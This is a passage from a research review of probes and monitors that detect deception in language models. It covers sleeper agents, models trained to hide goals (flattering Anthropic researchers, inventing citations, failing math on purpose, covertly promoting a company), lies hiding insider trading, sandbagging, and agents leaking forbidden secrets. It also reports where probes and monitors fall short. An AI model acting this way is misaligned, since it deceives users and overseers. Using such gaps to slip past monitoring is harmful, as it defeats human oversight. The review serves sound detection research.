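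But the researchers measured the evil direction while the models wrote their answers, and compared successful attacks with failed ones. Any malicious answer might raise that measurement, whatever led the model to write it. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and they did not compare different triggers. One could compare them by giving a model a word trigger and a format trigger for the same misaligned character, reading the persona feature at the end of the prompt, and checking whether suppressing that feature disables both triggers.

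A persona feature might help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data, though the models still scored zero for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o models trained on a mix with 10 percent insecure code also scored zero on the standard questions, but misbehaved when prompts resembled that code. The feature's increased activity may therefore have been an early sign of conditional misalignment, but Wang and colleagues used a different mix and did not test those models with prompts resembling the bad data.

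## Probes tested on deception without a trigger phrase

Most of the triggers so far are things an experimenter could put into a prompt, such as a phrase, a date or an answer format. A model could also deceive people because of its goals or situation. For example, a model acting as a stock trader might hide an illegal trade from its manager, and a model with a secret agenda might deny having one. No particular word sets off these lies, so a detector has to rely on something other than a trigger word.

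A probe that catches the trader's lie could be detecting any of three things:

| What the probe detects | In the trader example | Evidence for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The manager has asked about the trade | The score is equally high when the model answers honestly |
| Intention | The model is about to hide the trade | The score is also high when the model hides it without saying anything false |
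| Falsehood | The model represents its answer as untrue | The same sentence scores high only when the model knows it is false |

The three usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate, as the cue and the intention were in the sleeper agents.

### Two early tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a version of the defection probe on models that nobody had deliberately taught to deceive. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or an imitation of it, to train small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. After training, human evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although hardly any more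 were correct. The evaluators accepted 47.9 percent of incorrect programs, up from 29.6 percent.

The researchers replaced the probe's single direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. The method worked well on a sleeper agent, but even the best setting was not much better than guessing on their own model. The probe failed to detect bad answers, but those answers may not have been deceptive. A model with seven billion parameters can easily write a faulty program without representing it as faulty, and then there is no intention or known falsehood for a probe to find.

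In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report another problem with the training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions, and it also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts. When they reran one of the story experiments with full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer earned reward by being persuasive but wrong. They did not retest the probe or rerun the programming experiment, so it is still unknown whether the probe would detect a model that knowingly misleads people.

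*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports much better results on lies that the model had reason to recognize as lies. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two sets of simple text, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other containing short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defense.

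Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary responses. Long responses dominate the pool, so the false alarm rate on short ones may exceed the intended 1 percent. When the researchers set the threshold using whole responses, the catch rate fell to 73.2 percent. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

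The training texts did not involve trading or safety evaluations, so the probe could not have learned those cues. It was probably detecting an intention to deceive, a known falsehood, or both.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A probe trained on lies a model was instructed to tell might miss lies the model tells on its own. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lies in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. The lies were either fabrications or omissions of a relevant fact.

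In one layer, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, averaged over the tokens of the response. Probes also transferred, though unequally:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies, response | Instructed lies, response | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies, response | Spontaneous lies, response | 0.981 |
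| Instructed lies, end of prompt | Spontaneous lies, response | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies, end of prompt | Spontaneous lies, end of prompt | 0.604 |

The last row contrasts sharply with the results for sleeper agents, whose defection was almost perfectly predictable at the end of the prompt. A sleeper agent's prompt determines whether it will defect, but in this experiment, whether the model would lie may not have been determined until it began to write. If so, a probe applied only to the prompt would give little warning of spontaneous deception.

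Steering also transferred from instructed to spontaneous fabrication. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication made the model honest in 97 percent of the scenarios where it had spontaneously fabricated an answer, compared with an average of 35 percent for random directions. This suggests that the two kinds of lie share some causal mechanism, though the sample was small and random directions are a weak baseline.

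Omissions help separate the intent to deceive from falsehood, because a response can leave out a fact without containing an untrue sentence. A probe trained to sort spontaneous responses into fabrications, omissions and honest answers identified 92 percent of instructed omissions, so it must have been detecting more than untrue statements. Transfer failed in the other direction, with a probe trained on instructed responses identifying only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

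Other work also suggests that deception has no single signature. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

 The second figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

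### Models trained to hide a goal

Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes can detect lies that a model was trained, rather than prompted, to tell. This requires a model that internally represents the truth while stating something false, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to deny something may have come to represent the denial as true, or may produce it automatically.

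Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models. Each version has a secret that it mentions in its written reasoning but denies in its answers. One kind secretly assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but it denies knowing the user's gender.

Probes did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. For the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. The researchers also trained a new probe on the model's replies to "did you lie?", and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81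 to 0.65.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with seven of these models and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Labeling these falsehoods requires no knowledge of the model. A hidden goal is a harder test, because whether denying the goal is a lie depends on which model is speaking.

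The main probe is a small transformer with about 7.6 million parameters. It takes activations from six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model, and combines them across both layers and tokens. To score a denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in each possible reply:

score = probe("Yes.") − probe("No.")

If the denial was a lie, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is the truth, so the score should be high. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as an unusual topic. Like the defection probe, this one had to be trained separately for each model, so its success doesn't show that the models share a direction.

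The researchers asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals that only other models had. They removed the written reasoning before applying the probe. For the last column, the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior, such as a math question the model had deliberately answered wrongly.

| Hidden behavior | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | AUROC of the model's own reply | AUROC after an example |
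|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company to business customers | 0.997 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Favors itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
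| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fails math questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The fourth column comes from a much simpler method that compares the model's own probabilities for "No" and "Yes" after the same question. Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the probe's. A similar comparison had failed on Anthropic's sleeper agent. Simple linear probes, combined across layers, had a median of 0.90, so the larger probe added little here.

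These figures cover only lies for which the model's reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so they may overstate how well the probe would detect reflexive denials.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the math model may not believe it has a hidden goal until it has just acted on that goal. Another possible explanation is that the example puts a deliberately wrong answer in the conversation, so the later denial contradicts visible text, as the falsehoods in the training data do. Running the same conversations through the original Qwen model would help separate these explanations. If a probe on that model also gave high scores, the visible contradiction would be enough to explain the improvement.

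The cloud-company model is the best evidence that the probe detects falsehood. The model promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally for free customers. In validation tests, it recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 to free customers. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials that it had this goal when the user was an enterprise customer, but only 2 percent when the user was a free customer and the model had no such goal.

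The question's topic can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both kinds of customer. Customer type alone can't either, because honest denials to enterprise customers scored low. The probe might still be detecting the combination of an enterprise customer and a question about the hidden goal, which is the same ambiguity as with the sleeper agents. The topic may also have had some effect, because AUROC for free customers was 0.745, above the chance level of 0.5. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably have missed the hidden goal.

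Probes trained on the same data also detected falsehoods that the researchers had not planted. Chinese models sometimes give untrue answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. However, the researchers excluded 81 to 92 percent of the answers as neither clearly deceptive nor fully truthful. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences between topics may have made the task easier.

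Probes for falsehood can also help catch harmful actions. In one test, agents had secret instructions to carry out a side task, and after each action the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The negative examples included earlier actions by the same agents, so the probe was not just detecting the secret instructions.

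### Just before an agent gives in

An agent can also misbehave without saying anything false. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied an agent that holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and has been told never to share it. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in.

A linear probe reads the activations at the last prompt token each time the agent is about to write or use a tool. Raghav compared each leak only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round, so detecting that someone had asked for the secret would not raise the probe's score. The table gives AUROCs for scenarios not used to train any detector.

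| Detector and question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Trained text classifier: will this call leak it? | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Untrained text monitor: will this call leak it? | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Probe: will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Probe: will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The text classifier uses word frequencies and ignores word order. It learned from the same labeled calls as the probe but had no access to activations, so the probe's advantage over it, only about 0.04 in each model, measures what activations add. The untrained monitor, a commercial language model, had neither activations nor labeled examples. Since activations added little, most of the probe's lead over that monitor came from training on labeled examples.

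The classifier's success means the conversation contains strong cues that a leak is coming. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on those cues, since a persuasive message could both change the wording and create an intention to share the secret. But a high probe score alone is not evidence that the probe has detected an intention.

To test whether the probe detects more than obvious cues, one could run the agent many times on each of several similarly worded prompts and check whether the probe's score tracks how often the agent leaks. The score could not predict which runs of a given prompt would leak, because the activations at the last prompt token would be identical each time.

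The probe also did not reliably distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 97 to 100 percent of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. At other times, it flagged 61 percent of forbidden disclosures and 33 percent of permitted ones. Raghav concludes that the probe mostly detects an upcoming disclosure rather than a violation. It does not detect falsehoods either, because the secret the agent discloses is real.

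The warning comes too late to predict which agents will eventually give in, but it could still stop a message before it is sent. On separate test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5 percent of the calls in episodes where the agent never leaked. Stopping an agent at every alarm would be costly, because such an episode had a median of 23 calls. If each call had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

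1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 0.69

In practice, 59 percent of these episodes had one. A stricter threshold that stopped about 5 percent of them caught only 26 percent of the leaking episodes.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a similar result for agents about to take unauthorized actions. A detector using internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.941 at the moment of decision. It flagged 84 to 98 percent of violations, but also 7 to 14 percent of important actions that the agent had permission to take. Overall, it did not significantly outperform a trained text classifier, and it did slightly worse than a monitor that read the agent's reasoning.

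Permission and pressure were also hard to separate in Raghav's experiment, because nobody pressed the agent for the values it was allowed to share. A better test would have the second agent press equally hard for permitted and forbidden values. If the probe gave both disclosures the same score, it would be detecting the pressure or that the agent was about to disclose a value. A higher score for the forbidden disclosure would be evidence that the probe detects an intention to break the rule.
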